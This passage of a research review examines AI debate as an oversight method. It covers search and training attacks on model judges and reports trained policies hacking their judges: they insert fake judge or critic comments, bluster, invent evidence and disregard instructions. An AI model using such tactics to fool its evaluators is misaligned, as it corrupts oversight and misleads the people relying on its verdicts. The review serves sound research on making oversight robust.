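Twenty-eight problems are too few for firm conclusions, and the estimates become noisier as selection increases because they depend on fewer candidates. The debaters also could not reason privately, so critics sometimes raised several false objections before they found a real one, which made the judge less likely to believe them. The search treats each problem separately, so it cannot discover a trick that works on many problems.

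### Evolving strategies instead of arguments

One way to look for such tricks is to test general strategies on many questions and select the best. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, the strategies are short instructions on how to argue, for instance by using logic, claiming authority or deceiving the judge. The search started with 35 instructions, five in each of seven families. In each generation, debaters following the instructions competed in a tournament, the search dropped the lower-rated half of each family, and a language model wrote variations on the rest.

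After 20 generations, the search had tried 385 instructions. For comparison, the researchers had a model write another 385 from a few examples, without tournament feedback. Excluding one family in which the search deliberately kept the losers, the evolved instructions averaged an Elo rating of 544 and the others 412. The evolved instructions were also more varied. But an attacker would use only the best instruction, and these averages do not show how much stronger the best attack became.

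More persuasive instructions generally led to more accurate verdicts. In one experiment with the smallest model, the correlation between an instruction's rating and the judge's accuracy on new questions was 0.89. But the experiment used only ten questions and included the deliberately bad instructions, which widen the range of ratings and so probably strengthen the correlation.

The order in which the families succeeded is less reassuring. In the run for which the paper shows the full history, instructions based on logic improved fastest and led for most of the search, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. With only one run, the change may be due to chance, but it is also what one would expect if honest methods are easier to find and dishonest ones win more once the search has had time to refine them. An experiment that stopped after 15 generations would have missed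 the change, and a best-of-16 search might miss it too. The paper concludes that developers should not optimize for persuasion alone, because this can encourage deception.

The search also compared this objective with one that rewarded pairs of debaters for helping the judge reach the correct answer. Strategies selected for persuasion usually lost less of their accuracy on new questions than those selected for helping the judge, by up to about 14 percentage points. This is an advantage for a debater that relies on good evidence. But a misleading strategy that carried over equally well would be more dangerous than an argument that works only once, because training could reward it in every debate.

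### Gradient-guided search

Best-of-n and evolutionary search treat the judge as a black box that returns scores. A gradient-guided search also uses the judge's weights. Its objective is to find the text t that maximizes

ln w(q, t),

where w is again the probability that the judge chooses the wrong side on question q. With the weights, the search can concentrate on the changes to the text that look most promising, so it needs far fewer blind guesses. An attacker who cannot get a judge's weights can still run the search on an open model and test whether the result also works on the closed one.

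The objective doesn't require t to make sense, so if a meaningless string raises w more than a good argument does, the search will select the string. Imagine a string of 20 tokens, each of which the debater model would write with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. An attacker who always submits it is 200 nats from the model's normal writing, compared with at most 1.8 for best-of-16, and finding it by sampling would take about e²⁰⁰ attempts. The string may work only because of how one network happens to process those tokens, and a person reading it would have no reason to change their mind.

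The attacker can ask for more natural text by maximizing

ln w(q, t) + λ ln P(t)

instead, where P(t) is the probability that a language model would write t. A larger λ produces more ordinary text but never a stronger effect on the judge. Results with a high λ are the more useful ones for studying people, since a person could at least read them as arguments. A developer who trains debaters against a model judge has to worry about both kinds, because the judge's verdict sets the reward whether or not the text makes sense. One precaution is to reject any speech that a language model rates as extremely improbable. This would catch most gibberish, but arguments chosen by best-of-n would usually pass, because the debater model wrote them in the ordinary way.

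## Training debaters against a model judge

Best-of-n selection and gradient-guided search leave the debater unchanged, so an attacker has to search again on every question. Training uses the judge's verdicts to update the debater's weights. A trick that earns a high reward on one question becomes more likely on all the others, and the debater may end up using it on every question without searching.

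### How an exploit spreads

Researchers call the model in training the policy. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt and the judge scores them. Each response then receives an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where rᵢ is its reward and r̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less probable.

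To see how quickly a trick can spread, suppose a debater uses it in a fraction u of its speeches and gains an average reward of Δ by doing so. In a simple model of training, every update multiplies the odds of using the trick by the same factor, so after t updates

u/(1 − u) = u₀/(1 − u₀) × e^(ηΔt),

where u₀ is the fraction at the start and η is the size of each update. If ηΔ is 0.1, a trick that begins in one speech out of 10,000 will appear in half of them after 92 updates. Best-of-16 selection would submit the same trick in at most 16 debates out of 10,000.

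This matters only if the trick works on many questions, and Kenton and colleagues found signs that judge exploits generalize in this way. They compared the reward each policy earned on its training problems with the reward it earned on new ones. The gap was much larger for a policy trained on the true answers than for policies trained on a judge's verdicts, especially with only a fifth of the training problems. Learning to convince the judge therefore carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. They suggest this is because a judge makes similar mistakes on all sorts of questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

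Low reward on new problems is a familiar sign that a policy has merely memorized its training problems. This sign can be missing when a policy has learned to exploit the judge, because the policy can then earn high rewards on both training problems and new ones.

### Rising reward, falling correlation

To detect judge hacking, Kenton and colleagues compare verdicts with the true answers by means of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, FN the number of correct ones it rejects, FP the number of wrong ones it accepts and TN the number of wrong ones it rejects. Then

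MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The MCC is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. The table shows three imaginary sets of 100 verdicts. In each set, 60 of the solutions are correct.

| Stage | TP | FN | FP | TN | Proposer's reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
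| The proposer exploits the judge | 58 | 2 | 32 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| The critic exploits the judge | 15 | 45 | 2 | 38 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

In the second row, the proposer's reward has risen by half, although its solutions are no better than before. The third row shows the opposite failure, in which a critic has persuaded the judge to reject most of the correct solutions. The MCC drops by about the same amount in both cases. Accuracy can stay high despite such a failure when most solutions are correct. If 75% of the solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 75% accurate, but its verdicts contain no information, and its MCC is 0 by convention.

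The MCC depends partly on the policy's ability. A judge that accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones has an MCC of 0.70 when 65% of the solutions are correct and 0.68 when 75% are. A small decline during training may therefore mean only that the policy has improved.

### One player or two

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. The researchers set aside half of the problems for validation. The judge solved 66.7% of these on its own, and the model being trained started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

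They compared three sources of reward. In the single-player version, a proposer wrote a solution and the judge evaluated it alone. In the debate version, the judge also read a critique arguing that the solution was wrong. The third version had no judge and rewarded the proposer when its final answer matched the known one. This gives a rough upper limit on what the policy could learn. One model played both proposer and critic, using different prompts. About half of each batch trained each role, and both roles could reason privately before writing. The proposer's reward was the average of eight verdicts, as described earlier, and the critic received the remainder.

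Earlier training experiments, such as *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, assigned each debater an answer to defend, which was wrong half the time. Here the proposer chose its own answer, so training could make its answers better or worse.

At its peak, the single player solved 72.6% of the validation problems, compared with 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for training on the true answers, which serves as the upper limit. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the single player and that limit. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they admit this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison pools three single-player runs and four debate runs, and only one run used the true answers.

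After accuracy peaked, the single player's accuracy declined and the judge's MCC fell while the player's reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and the MCC remained stable for much longer. This difference matters more in practice than the two extra percentage points, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

The single player had learned to insert comments into its solutions in the voice of the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and declared some problems to be flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge itself had not changed, but the player had found text that made it check less. Experimenters should record the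 judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts, because the verdicts alone would not reveal this effect.

With debate, most of these habits did not develop, and the judge went through the solution and the critique step by step. The proposer still relied on shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

Some of the difference may come from the training settings. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch improved the proposer's solutions. So at any given step, the debate proposer had been under less pressure to exploit the judge than the single player had. The proposer still learned enough to reach a higher accuracy, and tests against slightly earlier and later opponents suggest that both roles had largely stopped improving about 40% of the way through training. But comparing the debate proposer and the single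 player at equal distances from the starting model would show more clearly how much of the protection comes from the critic.

They also told the proposer to give wrong answers. At first it obeyed, but training overrode the instruction and its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. Instructing a model to mislead is therefore a poor substitute for training when the aim is to find out what behavior a reward will produce.

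### The critic takes over

The stable debates depended on a limit on critique length. In preliminary experiments without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer ones. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. If the judge rejects nearly everything, good and bad solutions earn almost the same reward, so the proposer has little to learn from.

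They also point to the order of play. The critic sees the finished solution and can adapt its attack to it, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand attacks it hasn't seen.

To restore the balance, Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it went over. Training stayed stable under all three limits. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated, but the proposer's accuracy held up. The limits also make it harder for the critic to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers conclude that debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless the developer restricts them.

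The critic also ignored its instructions. One prompt told it to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest case against the solution. Early in training it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did under either prompt. It usually persuaded the judge when it pointed out steps that the proposer had really skipped, but usually failed when it complained about ambiguous wording in the problem.

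The critic's behaviour may not matter, because the developer keeps only the proposer's first response after training. Kenton and colleagues therefore compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. By this standard, a critic may lie as long as the proposer becomes more accurate. They still dislike the amount of bluster in their transcripts, because the restrictions that control it could also suppress valid criticism. For research on judges, the critic's tricks are valuable in themselves because they show what persuades the judge to reject correct work.

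Another experiment suggests that the same judge is hard to correct. Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained the critic with access to the true answers. When they rewarded the critic for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned the task reasonably well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or that the judge tended not to change its verdict. Testing a protocol with such a judge can make it look worse than it would with a judge that responds to good arguments.

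### When hacking got worse

Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with those of a concurrent study of similar design, in which debate training increased judge hacking. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and they debated easier competition problems before a weaker judge. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In a version with more turns, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply.

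According to Kenton and colleagues, the problems were too easy for these models because the policy could already solve most of them and the judge could evaluate most of the solutions. They think this is why the other team handicapped the policy by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. The other team attributes the hacking to the rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection and let it speak last. Both explanations are plausible, and the same rules caused trouble at Google DeepMind until the word limits were in place.

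An honest critic also earns little reward when problems are easy. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that wins only against wrong ones earns an average reward of 0.05, and it can earn more only by misleading the judge. If 75% are correct, it can earn 0.25 honestly. A critic's incentive to deceive therefore grows as the proposer improves, so a debate that starts balanced may become unbalanced.

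The proposer could improve while the judge got worse because the advantage formula depends only on differences in reward within a group. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. Correct solutions still earn four times as much reward on average, so training pushes the proposer in the right direction. But if 60% of the solutions are correct, the judge's MCC is only 0.21. An experimenter who reported only the proposer's accuracy would miss this serious weakness in the judge, though the MCC alone might wrongly suggest that training had failed.

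### How much room there is to be fooled

If no critic is present, the proposer's own accuracy limits how far the judge's acceptance rate can drift from the truth. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, writes the gap between the share of answers the judge accepts and the share that are correct as

gap = (1 − a)f − am,

where a is the share of correct answers, f is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and m is the share of correct answers it rejects. Since f cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a. For a policy that solves 20% of its problems the limit is 80 percentage points, and for one that solves 73% it is 27.

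Zhou came close to this limit with a small Qwen3 model that wrote answers to grade-school mathematics problems, judged them and trained on its own preferences. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The accepted wrong answers were tidy solutions with arithmetic mistakes. They were shorter on average than before, so the model had not simply learned to write more. When Zhou rewarded true answers instead, acceptance and accuracy did not diverge. The gap between them was only 9 to 13 points when the model could reason at length and solved 76% to 88% of the problems.

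To expose a judge's weakness, an experimenter needs questions that the debater often gets wrong. A small gap on easy questions mainly shows that the debater made few mistakes for the judge to accept.

Making the judge commit to its own answer before evaluating the proposed one reduced false acceptances from 72% to 1%. Telling it to recompute the answer without committing first had not worked. Zhou explains this with a second limit: the judge's false-acceptance rate cannot exceed its own error rate if its answer is independent of the candidate's and it accepts only an exact match. Under those conditions, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. This judge could solve about 93% of the problems. A judge that could solve few of them would have a much weaker guarantee and would also reject most correct answers, so this remedy helps least on the hard questions that debate is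 meant for.

### Is it the judge or the gap?

Hacking of the judge may depend on how capable the judge is or on how far the policy exceeds it. Kenton and colleagues write that hacking worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy, and in another experiment a judge that was weakened further was hacked faster. But weakening the judge both lowers its capability and widens the gap, so this result can't distinguish between the two explanations.

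Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them by training two small policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight judges in 12 combinations. There was no critic. Each judge read a solution to a grade-school problem and gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first. The reward came from the probabilities the judge assigned to the two possible words.

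To measure how badly training fooled a judge, Wang used

h = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀),

where f₀ and f are the shares of wrong answers the judge accepts before training and at a later point. At h = 0 the judge is no easier to fool than before, and at h = 1 it accepts every wrong answer. The average of h late in training gives the depth of the hacking, and the first step at which it stays above a threshold gives the pace.

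Judges that were better at telling right from wrong answers at the start tended to be fooled less deeply. Wang measured this ability by the AUC, the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Its rank correlation with depth was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Within each family of models, the larger judge was fooled less deeply. But size alone is a poor guide to depth, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

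It is less certain that the judge's advantage over the policy determines how quickly the judge is fooled. In one comparison planned in advance, the smaller policy faced a judge with 3 billion parameters and the larger policy faced one with 7 billion. The smaller judge was fooled 3.5 times sooner even though it had the greater advantage over its policy, which suggests that this advantage is not decisive. A second planned comparison pointed the same way, but with only 12 combinations Wang could not formally separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of its advantage over the policy.

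The experiment also provides little evidence about the situation debate is meant for, in which the judge is less capable than the debaters. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, performed all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the results.

The policy's average accuracy did not rise by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 combinations. The worst cases resemble the second row of the table above, except that accuracy also fell. Against one of the weaker judges, the smaller policy's share of correct answers fell from 33% to 9%, while the share that the judge accepted rose from 68% to 100%. Training on true answers improved the larger policy by about five points but gave no clear gain for the smaller one, so the lack of progress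 is not entirely due to the judge.

These results favour choosing judges from several model families and measuring each judge's AUC before training debaters against it. A single model chosen for its convenient size could be unusually robust or unusually easy to fool.

### Which flaw training finds first

A judge may have dozens of known flaws, and a policy will usually exploit only a few of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict the first one from what they call its exposure. If the policy writes N responses per training step, produces a certain pattern with probability p and the judge wrongly accepts that pattern with probability f, then

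exposure = N × p × f,

which is the number of responses per step that training is expected to reward for this pattern. Take N = 256, as in their experiments. A pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy writes only once in 1,000 responses has an exposure of 0.23. One that the judge accepts only 30% of the time but the policy writes once in 100 responses has an exposure of 0.77, so training should find it first.

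Lyu and colleagues tested this with 14 patterns of empty answer, such as stray symbols or bare claims to be correct. The judges had a reference solution to compare each answer with, so accepting an empty one was a crude failure. The policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, so the researchers added them at different rates to the data they used to prepare it for training.

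Exploitation occurred in 12 of 36 main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of these runs, and the pattern the policy wrote most often in only two. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted just two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions. The pattern with the higher exposure was exploited first in all six. The time until exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, as one would expect if a pattern must be rewarded a certain number of times before the policy exploits it.

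All the exploitation happened on hard problems, and the advantage formula explains why. In a group of eight responses of which the judge accepts a fraction q, each accepted response has an advantage of

√[7(1 − q) / (8q)].

On hard problems, vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses early in training, which gave an accepted response an advantage of nearly 1.9. On easy problems they accepted almost two thirds, and the advantage was about 0.7. Training therefore reinforces a successful exploit more strongly when honest attempts usually fail. This is a bad sign for scalable oversight, which is concerned with hard questions.

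Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often eventually overtook the first one. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the original winning pattern by rule in two runs, another took its place, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later. Patching one weakness at a time may therefore achieve very little.

Predicting what training will do thus requires knowing both the judge's flaws and how often the debater would produce the text that triggers each one. Best-of-n selection reflects both factors because, unlike gradient-guided search, it samples from the debater itself. In the main runs, no pattern took hold with an exposure below 1.92, which corresponds to about 0.75% of responses being rewarded for that pattern. If this threshold applied elsewhere, 400 sampled responses would include at least one rewarded for a pattern at the threshold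 95% of the time. A modest search would then be a useful check before training, provided the researcher has the correct answers and can recognize a wrongly accepted response.

However, the threshold comes from one small policy with planted patterns. A larger model could find tricks too rare to appear in a sample of 400, and a debater's misleading arguments are much harder to sort into 14 categories.

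### Training for persuasion and invented evidence

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to act as prosecutors in historical criminal trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor made three speeches to a model acting as a juror, which reported its probability of conviction after each one. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

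This setup is close to forced consultancy, since the prosecutor always argues for conviction and nobody replies. After 100 training steps with a juror that started at 10%, the smaller of the two main models raised the juror's probability by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 49 before training. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also misrepresented genuine evidence more often and pressed the juror harder to change its mind. Fabrication also increased in two settings they had not trained in, one about selling houses and one about nutrition.

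The trained prosecutor used false information in 73% of cases when the juror started at 50%, and in nearly 100% when the juror was more sceptical and started at 10%. The judge that was harder to persuade was therefore less safe to train against. Its resistance increased the pressure to invent evidence, presumably because the real evidence rarely moved it as far.

False information and some legitimate tactics, such as logical argument, were among the tactics most strongly associated with a higher final probability of conviction. The reward did not depend on whether a tactic was legitimate. These are correlations, although Wei and colleagues adjusted for differences between cases and experimental set-ups.

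Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. Wei and colleagues gave the models fabricated claims and asked whether they were true. As training progressed, the models became worse at recognizing the same fabrications, and they did worse when answering as the prosecutor than when answering outside that role. Training for persuasion seems to have weakened their understanding of the evidence. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a debater recognizes its own false claims as false.

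Reducing the reward for each misleading tactic that a model auditor detected cut the number of such tactics by more than half, but the prosecutor became much less persuasive than one trained without the penalty. Training the models to recognize fabrications made them nearly perfect at that task but hardly changed how they argued. The same model served as juror and auditor, so anything it tends to overlook could have affected both the rewards and the count of fabrications.

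An opponent with access to the evidence could have challenged the invented claims, but this experiment can't show how many would have survived. In the debates about stories described earlier, software verified every quotation. Such a check would catch invented testimony, but a prosecutor could still quote real testimony and misstate what it proves.

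## How closely model judges resemble human judges

The searches and training runs described so far mostly targeted model judges. How much they reveal about people depends partly on how similarly people and models judge debates that nobody has optimized to mislead them. Large differences in verdicts on such debates would be a reason to doubt that the same attacks work on both, though similar verdicts would not prove that they do.

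### Accuracy with and without debate

In a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, 21 people judged 47 questions, and both debaters selected their arguments for persuasiveness. Debate raised accuracy by 28 percentage points for both people (from 60% to 88%) and GPT-4-Turbo, the best model judge (from 48% to 76%). Consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, added 18 points for people but only 6 for the model.

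These averages don't show whether people and models were wrong about the same debates, but they probably share some errors. Khan and colleagues reviewed the wrong human verdicts and found that the debater on the correct side had chosen poor quotations in 67% of those debates, while the judge had made an invalid leap of logic in only 2%. If a debate contains little good evidence for the truth, a model may well reach the same wrong verdict.

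Other results suggest that different things persuade people and models. Model judges rated one of two weaker debaters 139 Elo points above the other, enough to win 69% of debates between them. But when each debater argued against a copy of itself before human judges, the results for the two debaters were very similar. This evidence is indirect, since people never saw the two debaters argue against each other.

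Pooling verdicts also helped people more than it helped GPT-4-Turbo. Combining several people's verdicts on a question, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Combining three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts added about 4 points, and further verdicts added nothing. This is consistent with different people making different mistakes while one model repeats its own, although some of the human gain may have come from pooling over debates of varying quality.

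People and models were about equally accurate in a later study of claims about COVID-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o argued over whether a claim was true, and the judge could question them in each of three rounds. Across 448 sessions, people's accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. GPT-4o reached 69.8% as a judge, and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, reached 70.7%.

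Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o personas that matched the participants' age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Its accuracy rose to 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. Only models judged a second set of claims, about climate change, so those results can't be compared with human judgments.

### Agreement on debate speeches

Many debates have no established answer, so researchers can only measure how far judges agree on them. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) compared 23 models with people on 631 opening speeches about 76 controversial topics. Some speeches came from expert human debaters and the rest from automated systems. Fifteen experienced raters had scored each speech from 1 to 5, and the models received similar instructions. Judges read each speech on its own, without an opponent's reply, so the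 task was simpler than judging a debate.

Their main measure was weighted kappa,

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the observed agreement, with partial credit for near misses, and c is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept the same mix of scores but assigned them at random. Sternlicht and colleagues calculated the average kappa for pairs of people who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, and then replaced one member of each pair with a model. Some models agreed with the remaining person about as well as another person did, and Qwen2.5-72B agreed slightly better.

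But the stronger models also gave lower scores than people. Qwen2.5-72B gave speeches by human experts about 4 points, as people did, but it gave speeches written by GPT-2, an early language model, only about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Lower scores can change the winner of a debate only if the model marks one side down more than the other, as it might if it scores one style of writing more harshly.

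How human a model seems also depends on the measure. Sternlicht and colleagues checked how well each model's ranking of the speeches matched the ranking by average human score. Llama-3.1-70B did better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on this test but worse on kappa. The two measures can differ because a judge who gives every speech one point less than a person does will rank the speeches identically without agreeing on any score. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a general comparison of 54 model judges with human raters, 36 models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human raters, but only 27 of those also passed a test based on kappa.

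Agreement among models is even weaker evidence. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), an entry in a competition on automated debate, reports that leading models often agreed strongly when evaluating debates, partly because they belonged to the same family. Accuracy estimates based on their consensus did not reliably match the official scores.

### Ninety percent agreement without a shared error

Suppose a person and a model judge the same 1,000 debates, each with two possible answers, and each judge gets 50 wrong. If no debate misleads both of them, they disagree on 100 debates and agree on the other 900. They agree 90% of the time and share none of their errors. If each answer wins half the time, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is

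(0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

This nearly equals the average kappa of 0.801 between human raters in *Judge's Verdict*. A model that agrees with people as well as they agree with each other may therefore still have entirely different weaknesses.

Suppose the model still gets 50 debates wrong, but a different person gets 150 wrong, including all of the model's 50. This person also agrees with the model on 900 of the 1,000 debates. An attacker who finds the 50 debates that mislead the model will mislead this person with all of them and the previous person with none, even though both people agree with the model 90% of the time.

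With two possible answers, the relationship is

agreement = 1 − h − m + 2s,

where h is the person's error rate, m is the model's and s is the share of debates that both get wrong. Anyone who knows the agreement rate and both error rates can therefore calculate s. Rahman and colleagues report that GPT-4o without a persona agreed with people on 67.9% of their debate verdicts. If the published accuracies describe the same sessions, then

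s = (0.679 − 1 + 0.299 + 0.302) / 2 = 0.14.

The model was wrong in about 47% of the sessions in which the person was wrong, more than the 30% one would expect if their errors were unrelated.

With a persona, agreement in debates was 66.1%, and the same calculation suggests that the model was wrong in only about 30% of the sessions in which the person was wrong. The persona made the model more accurate but less likely to repeat human mistakes, which is a drawback if the model is meant to stand in for people. In consultancy, however, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. People also make different mistakes from one another, so comparing these rates with the agreement between two people on the same claims would show how much of the difference is specific to models.

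### Order, length and authority

Biases that affect both people and models are the most likely source of shared errors. A useful comparison would show people and models the same debates and vary one feature at a time, but most of the evidence comes from separate experiments.

The order of speakers can affect a model judge's decision. Liu, Liu and He (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, tested two OpenAI models on debates from a public website where an audience had voted for the winner. In a sample balanced by winner and by who spoke last, GPT-3.5 chose the side in favour of the motion 61% of the time when that side spoke last and 33% when it did not. GPT-4 also favoured the last speaker.

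The website's audience may have had the same bias toward the last speaker. Always picking the last speaker would have predicted the audience's choice in 67.5% of debates, though last speakers may also have won because they could answer everything the other side had said. GPT-4 predicted the audience's choice 86% of the time, while two of the researchers, who judged 75 of the debates themselves, predicted it 77% and 79% of the time. If GPT-4 and the audience both overrated the last speaker, this bias would have raised their agreement without making either a better judge.

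People may have favoured the first speaker in the debates about detective stories. Liu and colleagues found that people chose the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the study used only four stories and never changed the speaking order within a story, so the two stories in which the correct side spoke first may have been easier.

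Models can also favour an answer because of its position in the instructions. Khan and colleagues found that swapping the labels of the two answers affected GPT-4-Turbo about as much as it affected people, but affected GPT-3.5-Turbo much more. The direction of this bias varies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most models it tested preferred the first of two responses, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred the second option in the debates from the website. An experimenter can cancel much of this bias by asking a model twice with the positions swapped, as Khan and colleagues did.

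Length is a better candidate for a shared bias. *MTalk-Bench* (2025) compared how people and models judged pairs of spoken replies from AI systems. Both preferred longer replies, with a measured bias of 12.9% for people and 17.3% for models. People showed little preference based on the order of the replies, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the reply in the top position by 4.7%. These were conversations rather than debates, and longer replies may sometimes have deserved to win.

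Khan and colleagues saw the same preference for length in debates, where GPT-4-Turbo rated debaters higher when their instructions asked for 200 or 300 words per argument instead of 100. Liu and colleagues estimated that people shifted 11 percentage points towards the longer side in the detective debates. But the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3, and they had kept only versions that moved at least one model. Even if people generally prefer longer arguments, an experimenter cannot choose just any model to represent them, because *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that length bias varies between model families.

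The evidence on appeals to authority comes only from model judges. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) took up to 100 questions from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes. They then added seven types of persuasive phrases without changing the mathematics. Fourteen models scored the solutions from 0 to 5, and all of them scored at least some solutions higher with the added phrases.

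In an analysis of four judges on the six benchmarks, appeals to authority raised the average score in 18 of the 24 combinations of judge and benchmark, by an average of 2.5%. Appeals to the judge's supposed earlier verdicts raised it in 22 combinations, by an average of 3.6%. Flattery raised it in 16 and appeals to pity in only 7. The percentages leave out the cases in which a phrase failed or backfired, so the average effect over all cases was smaller.

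The effects look even smaller next to the scores given without persuasion. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-72B gave the flawed solutions 3.48 points out of 5 without any persuasion and 3.50 with an appeal to authority. A solution with one mistake may deserve partial credit, but scoring wrong work this generously is a bigger problem than the 0.02 points added by the appeal. Hwang and colleagues suggest that trained human graders might discount such phrases, but they had no human judges to test this.

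None of these experiments varied how confident a debater sounded and measured the effect on both people and models, so they don't show whether a confident tone influences the two differently. Some did measure the judges' own confidence. In Khan and colleagues' debates, people were underconfident relative to their accuracy and GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident. The model sometimes remained over 98% confident even when swapping the answer labels reversed its verdict. People were overconfident about COVID-19 claims, though, so underconfidence is not a general human trait that a model judge should imitate.

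The influence of existing beliefs is also hard to compare between model and human judges. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), a model judge's prior beliefs played a significant part in the results, but the experiment had no human judges. The paper warns that a model may not reproduce human judgment, particularly on subjective questions.

### Making model judges more human

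One way to make a model judge more like a person is to train it on human judgments. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the earlier debates between people. Accuracy improved when the model learned to give only the correct answer, but fell when it also learned to reproduce the human judges' written reasoning. The researchers suggest that copying human reasoning kept the model from learning to deliberate effectively. But accuracy doesn't measure how closely the model imitates people, because a good imitation should also make their mistakes. A better test would compare the model's errors with people's on debates outside the training data.

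Researchers at Google DeepMind have said they are training model judges to be better proxies for human judges. They use model judges mainly to speed up their research and expect people to do the judging when developers align a real system. They would want much more validation before giving models that role. They announced the training work without results, so it is not yet evidence about how such a judge would respond to optimized arguments.

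Training a model judge on human verdicts from ordinary debates would probably leave it with some weaknesses that people don't share. If a trick appears in one ordinary debate out of 10,000, a training set of 1,000 debates has a 90% chance of containing no example of it. The model could then match people closely on ordinary debates and still respond differently from them to the trick.

A method from 2026 specifies how a judge should change its mind instead of giving it examples. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, wrote equations from psychology and economics into a model's instructions. In one of them, a judge deciding between guilt and innocence updates its beliefs according to

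new odds of guilt = (old odds)^α × (strength of evidence)^β,

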